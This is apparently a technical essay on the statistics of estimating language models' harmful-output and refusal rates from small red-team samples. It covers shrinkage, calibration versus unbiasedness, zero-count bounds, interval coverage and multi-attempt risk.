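The sample variance uses each count's squared distance from the mean of 1. The category with five harmful answers contributes 16, the two with three contribute 8 together, the two with two contribute 2, and the ten with none contribute 10. These sum to 36, and dividing by 19 gives a sample variance of 1.89. If every category had a true rate of exactly 1%, the expected variance would be 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99. Chance alone would then produce a sample variance of at least 1.89 about once in a hundred such tests, so the categories' true rates probably differ.

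Under the beta-binomial model, the variance of a count is

n·m(1 − m) × [1 + (n − 1)/(s + 1)]

The factor in brackets appears because answers in the same category share a rate and therefore tend to be harmful or harmless together. Setting the formula equal to 1.89 gives

1 + 99/(s + 1) = 1.89/0.99 = 1.91

so s + 1 is about 108 and s is about 107. Rounding to 100 recovers the estimates in the first section's table. The fitted Beta distribution has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, comfortably inside the 1.7 points at which the bet stops paying.

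Other methods agree fairly closely. *Optimal shrinkage estimation of mean parameters in family of distributions with quadratic variance* (Xie, Kou and Brown, 2016) uses a moment formula that effectively divides by 20 instead of 19, which gives a strength of 121. It also proposes a method that assumes no particular distribution of true rates and picks the strength with the smallest total squared error, as estimated from the data. On these twenty counts, that method gives almost the same answer as the moment fit, so the pull of about one half doesn't depend on the Beta shape.

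The fitted prior depends heavily on the category with five harmful answers. That category provides most of the evidence that the categories differ, and its estimate is the one in dispute. Without it, the same calculation on the other nineteen gives a prior with a mean of 0.79% and a strength of about 275. An evaluator who used that prior would report 1.9% for the omitted category.

### The outlying category

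The main objection to pooling is that it lowers the average error while understating the most dangerous category. Stein raised it in the original paper, with a rough calculation. Suppose all but one of the k true means equal the target, and the last is √k standard errors away. When k is large, the rule moves every estimate about halfway to the target. The total error falls from k to about k/2, but half of the remaining error, about k/4, comes from the outlier, whose error would have been 1 without shrinkage. Stein wrote that "this extreme concentration of the error in one component may be intolerable".

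For twenty categories, √k standard errors is about 4.5 percentage points, because one standard error at a 1% rate is about one point. The worst case is therefore one category at roughly 5.5% among others near 1%, which is uncomfortably close to the example.

An extreme category partly limits its own shrinkage, because it increases the sample variance and so lowers the fitted strength of pooling. If the worst category had 10 harmful answers instead of 5, the fitted strength would fall from 107 to about 29 and the category's estimate would be 8%. This effect weakens as the number of categories grows. With 200 categories in the same proportions, changing one count from 5 to 10 would leave the strength near 89, and that category's estimate would be only 5.8%. Adding categories to a test can therefore make an outlier's estimate worse, even though it improves estimates on average.

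Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019), in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, found the same pattern in simulations based on 17 Facebook experiments. Each experiment compared between 3 and 72 versions of a message, and about 2.5% of users responded on average. They treated the full results as the truth, drew new samples a fifth as large, and shrank the estimates from those samples. Shrinkage reduced the error by about 15% on average and did not increase it in any experiment, but estimates for the most extreme versions tended to become less accurate, and their 95% intervals missed the true rate too often. Facebook could tolerate this because it wanted to pick a good message without being fooled by a lucky one, but for a safety evaluator the greater risk is that a dangerous category looks ordinary.

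If the fitted Beta distribution is right, categories with five harmful answers in 100 have true rates averaging 3%, so this count, the highest of twenty, is probably partly bad luck. But the same distribution puts the chance that a category's true rate exceeds 10% at about 1 in 34,000. Twenty small counts can't support that claim, and a new kind of jailbreak could easily make it false.

Vassend and colleagues argue that whether to minimize the error over a set of problems or within each one is a practical choice that the data can't determine. An evaluator who cares most about the largest error in any category gains little from pooling. Stein noted that under that criterion little or no improvement on the usual estimates may be possible.

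### Limiting the pull

Efron and Morris proposed a remedy they call limited translation, which shrinks each estimate as before but never moves it more than a fixed distance from its own measurement. In the baseball data, one version set the limit at 0.68 standard deviations. It cut the largest possible expected error for any one player from 4.60 times that of the plain average to 1.52 times, and kept 80% of the total gain from shrinking.

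They had Roberto Clemente in mind, whom they included because he was known to be exceptionally good. He hit .400 in his first 45 times at bat and .346 afterwards. Full shrinkage gave an estimate of .290, while the limited rule gave .351. But the limit made the estimate worse for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and hit .316 for the rest of the season. Full shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, and the limited rule raised it only to .218.

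In a red-team evaluation, Munson corresponds to a dangerous category that happens to produce a clean sample. Limiting how far pooling can move an estimate in either direction would keep that category's estimate low. An evaluator could instead limit only downward moves, so that high shares stay high and clean categories still rise toward the average. The estimates would then be too high in total, which seems acceptable if underestimates do more harm than overestimates.

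Another remedy is a mixture prior, which allows for outliers by assuming that most categories come from the fitted distribution but a few may come from a much wider one. The next table compares the remedies for a category with 100 answers, keeping m at 1% and s at 100. The limited rule lets an estimate fall by at most one percentage point. The mixture gives 95% of its weight to the fitted Beta distribution and 5% to a uniform distribution over all rates.

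| Harmful answers in 100 | Plain share | Full shrinkage | Limited fall | Mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 5% | 3% | 4% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 5.5% | 9% | 8.4% |
| 15 | 15% | 8% | 14% | 15.5% |

The mixture almost stops shrinking the estimate once a count is too high to be plausible under the fitted distribution. At 15 harmful answers it gives nearly the plain share (slightly more, because the uniform part pulls toward one half). At five it hardly helps, because bad luck in an ordinary category is still the more likely explanation. Only testing more prompts in that category would settle whether it is an outlier. The 5% weight is also a judgment, since twenty categories provide very little evidence of how often outliers occur.

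The two remedies are closely related. In *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, Koenker and Gu (2026) warn that pooled estimates can "fail spectacularly" for some individuals even when they do well overall. For normal measurements, they look for the rule with the smallest average error under a given prior, subject to a cap on the expected error at any single true value. The solution is the ordinary Bayesian estimate under a mixture of the original prior and the least favourable contamination. In a slightly simplified version with a normal prior, this is exactly Efron and Morris's limited rule, which shrinks proportionally near the centre and by a constant amount further out. If the original prior was right, the increase in average error is modest. Ghosh and colleagues (2009) likewise report that limited rules do not do too badly when the true value is near the group mean and do much better when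 it is far away.

The evaluator can also choose more carefully what to pool. Stein recommended breaking a large set of means into smaller groups and shrinking within each. Perlman and Chaudhuri (2012), in *Reversing the Stein Effect*, oppose shrinkage unless prior information singles out a target. A safety team often has some such information. Requests for help with cyberattacks and with malware probably test similar weaknesses in a model, but there is less reason to expect either to resemble requests for medical misinformation.

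Grouping categories can change the estimates a great deal. Suppose the five categories with two or more harmful answers all concerned technical attacks, and the evaluator had put them in one group before the test. Their average is 3%, and their counts vary less than binomial chance would predict, so the moment fit would give all five 3%. The other fifteen would all get 0.33%. The worst category still gets 3%, as it did when the evaluator pooled all twenty, but the four related categories now get 3% instead of 1.5% or 2%. If the evaluator had formed the same groups after looking at the counts, the contrast between 3% and 0.33% would be largely an artefact of the sorting. The evaluator therefore has to fix the groups in advance, and even then, five categories provide very little information about how much to shrink the estimates within their group.

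## Calibration and unbiasedness as competing requirements

For the worst of the twenty categories, the observed share of harmful outputs is 5% and the estimate using the fitted prior is 3%. Both figures come from rules that are right on average, but the rules average over different things.

### Two averages

An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true rate, whatever that rate is. For a category with a true rate of 5%, the plain shares average 5%, while the shrunken estimates (m = 1%, s = 100) average 3%.

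Estimates are calibrated if, for every value v they take, the cases estimated at v have true rates that average v. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days. Calibration is therefore defined over a population of cases, such as categories or models, and the prior describes how true rates vary across that population.

Suppose the fitted prior correctly describes the distribution of true rates across 10,000 categories, and an evaluator runs 100 prompts in each. The table gives the expected results for the lowest counts of harmful outputs.

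| Harmful answers in 100 | Plain share | Number of categories | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4,975 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 2,513 | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 1,263 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3% | 631 | 2% |
| 4 | 4% | 314 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 5% | 155 | 3% |

The shrinkage formula gives exactly the numbers in the last column, so the shrunken estimate is calibrated here. The plain share is not calibrated, because categories with a plain share of 0% have true rates averaging 0.5%, and those with a plain share of 5% have true rates averaging 3%. The plain shares still have the correct average of 1% over all 10,000 categories, because the underestimates at the low end cancel the overestimates at the high end.

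An evaluator can look for miscalibration without knowing any true rate by testing the same categories again on new prompts. In the twenty-category example, the ten categories that had no harmful answers should produce about five in their next 1,000 answers, and the worst category should produce about three in its next 100. The chance that all ten would again produce no harmful answers is less than 2%.

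Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Reporting 1% for every category would be perfectly calibrated, because the true rates average 1%, but readers couldn't tell from it which category to worry about.

### Why one estimate cannot have both properties

Suppose an estimate T were both unbiased and calibrated. Draw a true rate p from the prior, draw a sample at that rate, and average over many such draws.

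Because T is unbiased, it averages p at each value of p, so

average of T·p = average of p²

Because T is calibrated, p averages T at each value of T, so

average of T·p = average of T²

The average squared error is then

average of (T − p)² = (average of T² − average of T·p) + (average of p² − average of T·p) = 0 + 0

An estimate that is both calibrated and unbiased would have to equal the true rate every time. With 100 answers per category, that is possible only if all the categories share a single rate that the evaluator already knows, or if each category produces harmful answers either always or never.

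*A Note on Unbiased Bayes Estimates* (Bickel and Mallows, 1988) studied the conflict between calibration and unbiasedness. *Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors* (Consonni and Veronese, 1993) restates the result that the two are incompatible under any proper prior (one whose total probability is 1) if the unknown quantity has a finite average or is never negative. A harmful-output rate meets both of these conditions. *A Note on Bayes Estimates* (Bickel and Blackwell) had already extended the incompatibility beyond squared error to a wider class of loss functions.

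The plain share, x/n, is only an apparent exception, because the Bayesian formula that produces it uses an improper prior. This is the Haldane prior, which has no imaginary answers and weights each rate p by 1/[p(1 − p)], and those weights add up to infinity. The MIT lecture notes *Bayes estimation* (2003) point out that any proper prior with some probability strictly between 0 and 1 must give a positive estimate after a clean sample, when x/n is zero, so such a prior cannot produce x/n.

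Consonni and Veronese treat improper priors as limits of proper ones. They find that for a bounded quantity, such as a rate, the probability concentrates at the ends of the range in the limit. In safety evaluations, this means the plain share is calibrated when nearly every category is either entirely harmless or entirely harmful. In that case, 100 answers would reveal the rate almost exactly, so the theorem still holds.

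Each equation in the proof, on its own, bounds how much the estimates vary across categories. If T is calibrated, its average squared error equals the variance of the true rates minus the variance of the estimates. If T is unbiased, the error equals the variance of the estimates minus the variance of the true rates. Since an average squared error can't be negative, calibrated estimates vary at most as much as the true rates, and unbiased estimates at least as much. In the population of 10,000 categories, the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.99 percentage points, the plain shares 1.40 and the shrunken estimates 0.70.

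Neither plain shares nor shrunken estimates give an accurate count of the dangerous categories. About 490 of the 10,000 categories have true rates above 3%, but about 620 have plain shares above that threshold and about 150 have shrunken estimates above it. An evaluator who needs the count should calculate it from the fitted distribution rather than by counting either set of estimates.

### The same definition with the roles exchanged

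In *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*, Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015) develop a duality between the two requirements that goes back to their 1983 work. A grid can illustrate it, with a row for each possible true rate, a column for each possible count, and the probability of each combination in its cell. To check whether a rule is unbiased, the evaluator averages its estimates along each row. To find the Bayes estimate, which is the average true rate given the data, the evaluator averages the true rates down each column.

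For any reporting rule, the function of the true rate that best predicts the report, in squared error, is the average report at each rate. The rule is unbiased if this average equals the true rate, so the true rate is the best predictor of an unbiased estimate. The Bayes estimate is the average true rate at each count, which is the function of the count that best predicts the true rate in squared error. Exchanging the data and the unknown rate turns one definition into the other.

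Noorbaloochi and Meeden treat the row and column averages as a pair of linear operators and show that they are adjoint. In the grid, this means that if someone multiplies any function of the count by any function of the rate, the overall average is the same whether they sum the rows or the columns first. They use this to prove that the average squared error of a Bayes estimate equals the average of

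(true rate − average estimate at that rate) × true rate

The first factor is the negative of the bias. In the running example it is (p − 1%)/2, and the formula gives a typical error of 0.7 percentage points, which matches the direct calculation. The bias and error of a Bayes estimate are therefore closely related, and collecting more data reduces both.

The Bayes estimate and the average of unbiased estimates provably converge as the sample grows. With the fitted prior, the typical gap between the shrunken estimate and the plain share of harmful outputs falls from 0.7 percentage points at 100 prompts to 0.01 at 10,000. A gap of 0.01 points is small beside a rate of 1% but as large as a rate of 0.01%, so for very rare harms, calibration and unbiasedness still conflict at sample sizes that most evaluators would call large.

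### The best of ten models

Suppose an evaluator tests ten models on 100 prompts each, and every model has a true harmful-output rate of 1%. Each model has a 37% chance of producing no harmful outputs, so the chance that at least one of the ten produces none is about 99%. The chance that the worst of the ten shows a rate of 3% or more is 56%. A table of results could therefore rank models with the same true rate from 0% to 3%.

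The plain share of harmful outputs is an unbiased estimate for any model the evaluator names in advance, but it is biased downward for the model with the lowest share, because the evaluator picked that model partly for its luck. Here that model's share is on average almost one percentage point too low, which is nearly the entire true rate.

Calibrated estimates don't have this problem if the prior is right. If the ten true rates had come from the fitted prior, models with clean results would have an average true rate of 0.5%. Choosing one of them because it was clean would not make that estimate too low, since the estimate already takes the clean result into account. Here the prior is wrong because the ten models are identical, so 0.5% is still too low for the winner. An evaluator who fitted a prior to the ten counts would often find no more variation than chance produces and would pull every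 estimate most or all of the way to the group average.

Repeated testing creates the same bias with a single model. If a developer makes ineffective changes to a model with a true rate of 1% and runs 100 fresh prompts after each change, the chance that at least one of five runs produces no harmful outputs is about 90%. A shrunken estimate based only on that run would also be misleading, because the earlier runs are evidence about the same unchanged model. The simplest remedy in both cases is to choose the model first and then test it on new prompts, which makes the plain share unbiased again.

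### What to report after a clean sample

A sample with no harmful outputs is the hardest case for both requirements. The minimum-variance unbiased estimate of the rate is 0%, while a Bayes estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

*Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011) proposes a default prior that adds a third of an imaginary harmful answer and a third of an imaginary harmless one to the data. The prior is "neutral" because it makes the true rate about equally likely to be above or below the observed share of harmful answers. After 1 harmful answer in 40, the probability that the true rate is above the observed share is 51% under the neutral prior, 57% under the Jeffreys prior and 73% under the uniform prior.

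This balance is impossible when the count is zero, because a rate cannot be below 0%. Kerman acknowledges that the data then provide no evidence that the rate differs from zero, so any such evidence has to come from the prior.

One can avoid a prior by reporting an upper bound. If the true rate is p, a sample of n answers is clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

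p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is the "rule of three". After 100 clean answers it gives 3%, close to the exact value of 2.95%. If the true rate were above the exact bound, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule to surgeons who read reports of zero complications or have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves.

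The table compares the results when 0 of 100 answers are harmful. If a prior is right, the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound computed from that prior.

| Method | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Plain share, with the rule of three | 0% | 3% |
| Neutral prior | 0.33% | 1.5% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.50% | 1.9% |
| Uniform prior | 0.98% | 2.9% |
| Fitted prior (m = 1%, s = 100) | 0.50% | 1.5% |

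The three default priors give estimates that differ by up to a factor of three, and more clean data doesn't reduce that ratio. After 10,000 clean answers, the estimates are 0.0033%, 0.005% and 0.01%. Statisticians disagree about which default to use. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, support the uniform prior. Kerman attributes the uniform prior's reputation for caution to its pull toward a rate of one half.

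Calibration can decide between estimates only for a particular population. The near match between the Jeffreys estimate and the fitted prior in the table is a coincidence. If true rates averaged 0.1% with a prior strength of 1,000, categories with clean samples would have an average rate of 0.09%, and the Jeffreys estimate would be more than five times too high.

### Conservative or candid

A safety team that distrusts all these estimates may decide to report the highest defensible number as a precaution. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002) that this can backfire. Their main example is Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her parents needed to know how likely it was that she had the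 disorder.

Casey's chance of having the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, and nobody had seen a false positive in 13,000 tests. The rule of three puts that rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. With a prevalence of 1 in 250,000 and a test that detects nearly every real case, a rate at that bound would give Casey less than a 2% chance of having the disorder. The observed rate of zero would make it certain that she had it. Winkler and colleagues used a prior informed by medical experts, equivalent to one false positive in 1,000 tests, and so estimated the rate at 1 in 14,000. This gives Casey a 5.3% chance, about three times the figure from the "conservative" bound.

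Overstating the false-positive rate out of caution was reckless, because it made the illness look less likely. The same could happen with an automated judge that had raised no false alarms in 13,000 harmless answers. An evaluator who used the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be too quick to dismiss the first real alarm.

Bounds also cause trouble when people combine or compare them. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining probabilities from the rule of three compounds their pessimism, and that comparisons that mix methods can be incoherent. If twenty categories each have 100 answers and none are harmful, each category gets a bound of 3%, and the average of those bounds is also 3%. Applying the rule of three to all 2,000 answers together gives a bound of 0.15% for the overall rate.

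Suppose a model gave 150 harmful answers in 10,000, a rate of 1.5%, and a patched version gave none in 100. If the patch had changed nothing, there would be only a 22% chance of seeing no harmful answers in 100, so the evidence mildly favours the patch. Comparing the old version's rate of 1.5% with the patched version's upper bound of 3% would favour keeping the old version, but that comparison is incoherent because it sets an observed rate against a bound.

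Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analyst should be candid instead of conservative, using all the available information in the prior and reporting the whole resulting distribution. For predictions, the right summary is the mean of that distribution. Their second example shows how much the prior can change the result. An established contrast agent for medical imaging causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent. With a prior centred on the old agent's rate, their estimate is 0.022% and their 95% bound is 0.11%.

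Browne and Eddings responded later that year in *Letters to the Editor*. Browne argued that investigators who won't use a prior still need a bound, and offered 3/(n + 1.7) as a more accurate version of the rule for small samples. Browne also misstated the exact formula, writing 0.95 instead of 0.05. For 100 clean answers, that mistake would turn a bound of 2.95% into 0.05%. The reply noted the error and objected to the uncritical use of simple formulas, adding that small samples create "an obligation" to think hard about the prior.

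Eddings preferred to report how well each possible rate fits the data, and to list the rates under which the observed result is at least, say, one-eighth as probable as under the best-fitting rate. For 100 clean answers, these are the rates up to 2.1%. This method needs no prior, and readers can choose their own cutoff. Eddings agreed that decisions require realistic priors. The reply to Eddings said that decisions usually have to be made, and recommended that experimenters publish the data and the fit of each rate, but also commit to a prior and show how the conclusions change under reasonable alternatives.

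Winkler and colleagues derived their contrast-agent prior from two judgments, a mean and a value that the rate was 95% likely to be below, but Kerman points out that two such judgments may not determine a single prior. Kerman applied a similar method to a side effect seen in 2 of 1,400 patients and found two different priors that satisfied both judgments, one about five times as strong as the other. After 167 clean results, the weaker prior would give an estimate of 0.021% and the stronger one 0.069%, so someone who held both beliefs could not tell from them alone which estimate to report.

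The bound and the mean therefore suit different purposes. If a release rule requires the harmful-output rate to be below 1%, an upper bound of 3% correctly shows that 100 clean answers are too few. For forecasting harmful answers or comparing two versions, an estimate with a stated prior is more suitable than the bound.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

An interval around the estimate may spare the evaluator from choosing a single number, but it has to contain the true rate as often as stated. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this for small evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 datasets for each rate and each of four sample sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

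The usual 95% interval relies on a normal approximation and extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed proportion. At 100 questions, it contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse in smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, also had coverage below 95%. Both kinds of interval have zero width when the score is zero or perfect. The Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior both came close to 95% coverage.

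The Bayesian result in this experiment was guaranteed because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior. As Kerman notes, when true rates come from the analyst's prior, a 95% Bayesian interval contains the truth exactly 95% of the time on average. Bowyer and colleagues' checks with other distributions are more informative. In those checks, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples but improved quickly with more data. In a further simulation, where questions came in related clusters, only a Bayesian model that included the clustering reached its target coverage, which is relevant to red-team sets with many rewordings of one attack.

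None of these checks concentrated on rare events. The most extreme fixed success rate that Bowyer and colleagues tried was 95%, a 5% failure rate. The normal interval does worse at lower failure rates. By direct calculation for 100 prompts, it contains the true rate 63% of the time when that rate is 1%, and only about 10% of the time when it is 0.1%, because most samples then contain no failures and give an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals both contain the true rate 92% of the time at 1% and 90% at 0.1%.

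Even the uniform-prior interval fails when the true rate is low enough. A two-sided 95% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the probability, so after 100 clean answers it starts at about 0.025%. It never contains a true rate below that. Kerman shows that this happens for any sample of more than about 20, at rates below roughly 0.025/n. The interval then overstates the rate, which is the safer error, and an evaluator can avoid it by reporting only an upper limit.

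### Which population the prior describes

An estimate is calibrated with respect to a particular population, and a new model may not belong to the population behind the prior. Suppose an evaluator uses the prior with a 1% mean from earlier models, but the new model's rates across categories follow a distribution with a 3% mean and the same strength of 100. Categories with no harmful outputs in their samples would then have true rates averaging 1.5%, while the evaluator reports 0.5%. The shrunken estimate would be one percentage point too low on average at every count. The plain shares would still average 3%, because they are unbiased however the rates are distributed.

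This difference also affects how easily an evaluator can defend the result. *Single Observation Unbiased Priors* argues that when benefits depend on population figures, a foreseeable bias may be more objectionable than an unknown error that averages to zero, and is certainly harder to defend as fair. A developer whose new model is much safer than its predecessors could object in the same way to a prior that raises the model's estimated rates.

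Fitting the prior to the new model's own categories removes the error in the overall mean, but calibration over all twenty categories doesn't guarantee calibration within a subset of them. Suppose, as before, that the five categories with two or more harmful answers all concern technical attacks, and that this group is in fact more dangerous, with a true average rate of 3%. The pooled estimates for those five average only 2%. The estimates for the other fifteen average 0.67%, about twice the true 0.33%. These errors cancel over the twenty categories, so they don't show up in the overall average.

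Evaluators can reduce the damage from an unsuitable prior by making it weaker. Kerman advises against ever taking earlier data at face value and recommends a prior strength well below the earlier sample size, to allow for differences between trials. Software reliability engineers sometimes go further and use the worst prior consistent with what they know. Suppose an earlier model gave harmful answers 1% of the time in a test of 10,000, and a new model does so in 5 of 100 answers. A prior that counts all 10,000 earlier answers would pull the new model's estimated rate down from 5% to 1.04%. With a prior strength of 100 answers the estimate is 3%, and with a strength of 10 it is 4.6%. The earlier test cannot show which strength is right, because that depends on how much the new model differs from the old one.

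## Experiments that recover known benchmark rates from a few samples

Most of the calculations so far have started from assumed true rates. To test shrinkage on real language models, an evaluator needs cases where the true rate is known. Several research groups get these from benchmarks that already have a great many labelled answers. They hide most of the answers, estimate the rates from the few that remain, and check the estimates against the full set.

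Efron and Morris used the same design when they predicted baseball players' batting averages for the rest of a season from each player's first 45 times at bat. With recorded model answers, researchers can also redraw the sample hundreds of times and measure an estimator's mean squared error (MSE) directly.

The rate measured on the full set is itself an estimate, and a less reliable one when the event is rare. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, a few thousand recorded answers give that figure to within about a percentage point. If a prompt draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, 10,000 recorded attempts have a 37% chance of containing none, which would make the "known" rate zero.

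The full set also gives the rate only on the benchmark's own prompts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate this from the rate on the wider population of tasks that the benchmark is supposed to represent. If an evaluator tries M randomly drawn prompts N times each, the variance of the average as an estimate of the population rate is

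(τ² + w/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true rates between prompts and w is the average of p(1 − p) over prompts. More attempts reduce only the second term. Suppose the prompts' rates average 1% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 1 point with one attempt each and 0.33 with fifty, and it never falls below 0.3. An estimator could therefore recover a benchmark's rate perfectly and still be wrong about fresh prompts by a third of that rate.

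### Accuracy by topic

The most thorough test of small groups comes from Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They wanted to know how accurate a model is on each topic within a larger benchmark when some topics have only about ten questions. Their empirical Bayes estimate for a topic is

A/(σ² + A) × observed share + σ²/(σ² + A) × predicted share

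The prediction comes from a regression fitted to the topics in the sample. σ² is the sampling variance of the topic's observed share, and A is the average squared difference between the true accuracies and the predictions. The evaluator estimates A by subtracting the part due to sampling error from the squared differences between observed and predicted shares.

This is ordinary shrinkage toward a prior mean, except that each topic has its own prior mean. Suppose true accuracies typically lie 10 percentage points from the predictions, so A is 0.01. If a topic has 10 questions and an accuracy near 60%, σ² is 0.024 and the observed accuracy gets 29% of the weight. With 100 questions, the observed accuracy gets 81%.

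Fogliato and colleagues applied the formula to four small open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and repeated the sampling 1,000 times. On average, the empirical Bayes estimates had an MSE about 30% lower than the plain averages and 20% lower than the regression predictions alone. The gain over plain averages shrank only slowly with more data. The median ratio of the empirical Bayes MSE to the plain-average MSE was 0.81 with 10 questions per topic and 0.86 with 50.

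The regression used text embeddings (numerical summaries of what the questions were about), the models' confidence scores and an indicator for each model. Removing the embeddings made little difference, while removing the confidence scores or the model indicators worsened the estimates most. Most of the benefit seems to have come from simply shrinking the estimates toward what is typical for each model, which is encouraging for evaluators who lack more elaborate inputs.

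Shrinkage did worse than plain averaging in one case, the text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests. The empirical Bayes estimates had an MSE of 0.0016, which is 60% larger than the plain averages' 0.0010, though the paper treats the two as close. The typical error was about 4 percentage points with empirical Bayes and 3 with plain averages. The regression's predictions were off by about 14 points on these tasks, and the formula still gave them slightly too much weight.

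The empirical Bayes intervals have a related weakness. They were about 20% narrower than the ordinary ones, but on some benchmarks they contained the true accuracy only slightly more than 90% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Even in theory, their coverage is guaranteed only on average over all topics. Fogliato and colleagues warn that someone who cares about a few particular topics should not minimize the average error. This is the same objection raised earlier about the dangerous outlying category.

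The formula would also need a correction before it could be used on rare harms. The variance estimate it uses for accuracies is the usual one, share × (1 − share)/n, which is zero for a group with no harmful answers. The formula would therefore put all its weight on that group's observed 0%. It would adjust the observed rates most in the groups with the most harmful answers, because those have the largest estimated variance.

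In the twenty-category example, if the prediction for every category were the overall rate of 1%, the ten clean categories would stay at 0% and the worst would fall from 5% to 1.6%. The average over all categories would fall from 1% to 0.6%. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating one variance from the overall rate and using it for every category. The estimates are then 0.55% for the clean categories and 2.8% for the worst, close to the beta-binomial estimates. The method works well for accuracies around 60%, where using a separate variance for each category hardly matters, but at 1% that choice can make it fail badly.

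### Refusals, one prompt at a time

In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public prompt set. When the model gave its single most likely answer, it refused 98 of them. The researchers then randomly sampled up to 50 answers to each request, as a deployed model would produce them, and estimated how many requests the model refuses more than 95% of the time. The most probable number was 94. The repeated samples also revealed at least one request that the model almost never refused.

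Each request had its own Jeffreys prior, and its estimate used only the answers to that request. Suppose the model refused all 100 requests every time. After 10 attempts at each, a request would have about a 70% chance of having a refusal rate above 95%, so the expected number of such requests would be about 70. After 50 attempts each, it would be about 98. Pooling the answers would produce a similar number after far fewer attempts, because 1,000 refusals in a row are strong evidence about how the model treats such requests. Longjohn and colleagues list statistical models that share information between prompts as future work.

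There is no hidden set of answers to check the figure of 94 against. In simulations with known refusal rates, the estimates were also slow to approach 100% for a model that refused everything. This error is on the cautious side, but it comes from the prior, not the model's behaviour.

### The risk over many attempts

Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking, so the probability of getting at least one in k attempts can matter more than the rate for a single attempt. If the attempts are independent and the prompt's harmful-output rate is p, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers who test coding models call the same quantity pass@k, where success means a program that works, and safety researchers often call it the attack success rate at k attempts.

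An unbiased estimate exists when the evaluator has made at least k attempts. Choose any k of the n recorded answers. Because the answers are independent, those k are a fair run of k attempts, so the chance that they include a harmful one is exactly the risk in question. Averaging over every possible choice of k answers keeps the estimate unbiased and gives

1 − C(n − x, k) / C(n, k)

where x is the number of harmful answers and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove the result this way. It is the same averaging step that turned "look only at the first answer" into x/n, and because the count is complete, the formula is the MVUE of the at-least-one risk for a single prompt.

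With 1 harmful answer in 100, the formula gives 10% for ten attempts, 50% for fifty and 100% for a hundred. When k = n, the estimate is 100% if the evaluator saw any harmful answer and 0% otherwise. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, derive its variance in that case, (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n). For a true rate of 1% and 100 attempts, the standard deviation is 48 percentage points. Averaging over many prompts reduces this, and the average is the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful answer.

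No unbiased estimate of the at-least-one risk over k attempts can be made from n attempts when k is larger than n. The result goes back to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, and Walder and Karkhanis state it for pass@k. The probability of each possible count is a polynomial in p of degree n, so the average of any estimate based on n attempts is a polynomial of degree at most n. The at-least-one risk is a polynomial of degree k, so if k is larger than n, the two cannot be equal at every p.

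An evaluator who has 100 attempts per prompt and wants to estimate the risk over 1,000 attempts therefore has to choose among biased estimates, because no unbiased one is available.

The obvious plug-in estimate, 1 − (1 − x/n)^k, uses the observed share x/n in place of the true rate. It is too low on average because the formula curves downward, so errors in x/n do not cancel. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) gives the general argument. The bias can be very large for a rare harm. At a true rate of 0.1%, the risk over 1,000 attempts is 63%. A sample of 100 attempts contains no harmful outputs about 90% of the time, which makes the estimate 0%. Otherwise the estimate is almost exactly 100%, so it averages 9.5% across samples.

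In this problem, shrinkage raises the estimated risk because the plug-in rule assigns zero probability of failure to any prompt with no harmful outputs in its sample, while a fitted prior gives such prompts some chance of failing later.

### Forecasting beyond the sample

Kazdan and colleagues tested this using 100 to 200 problems per benchmark, with records of 10,000 attempts at each problem. One benchmark was AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and the others covered competition mathematics and programming. They kept only a few of the attempts, fitted a beta-binomial model to the counts, and forecast the share of problems with at least one success in 10 to 1,000 attempts.

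Under a Beta distribution with a = s·m and b = s(1 − m), the probability of k harmless answers in a row is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

Each factor is the probability that the next answer is harmless, given that all the earlier ones were. The factors rise toward 1 because each harmless answer makes it more likely that the prompt is one of the safer ones.

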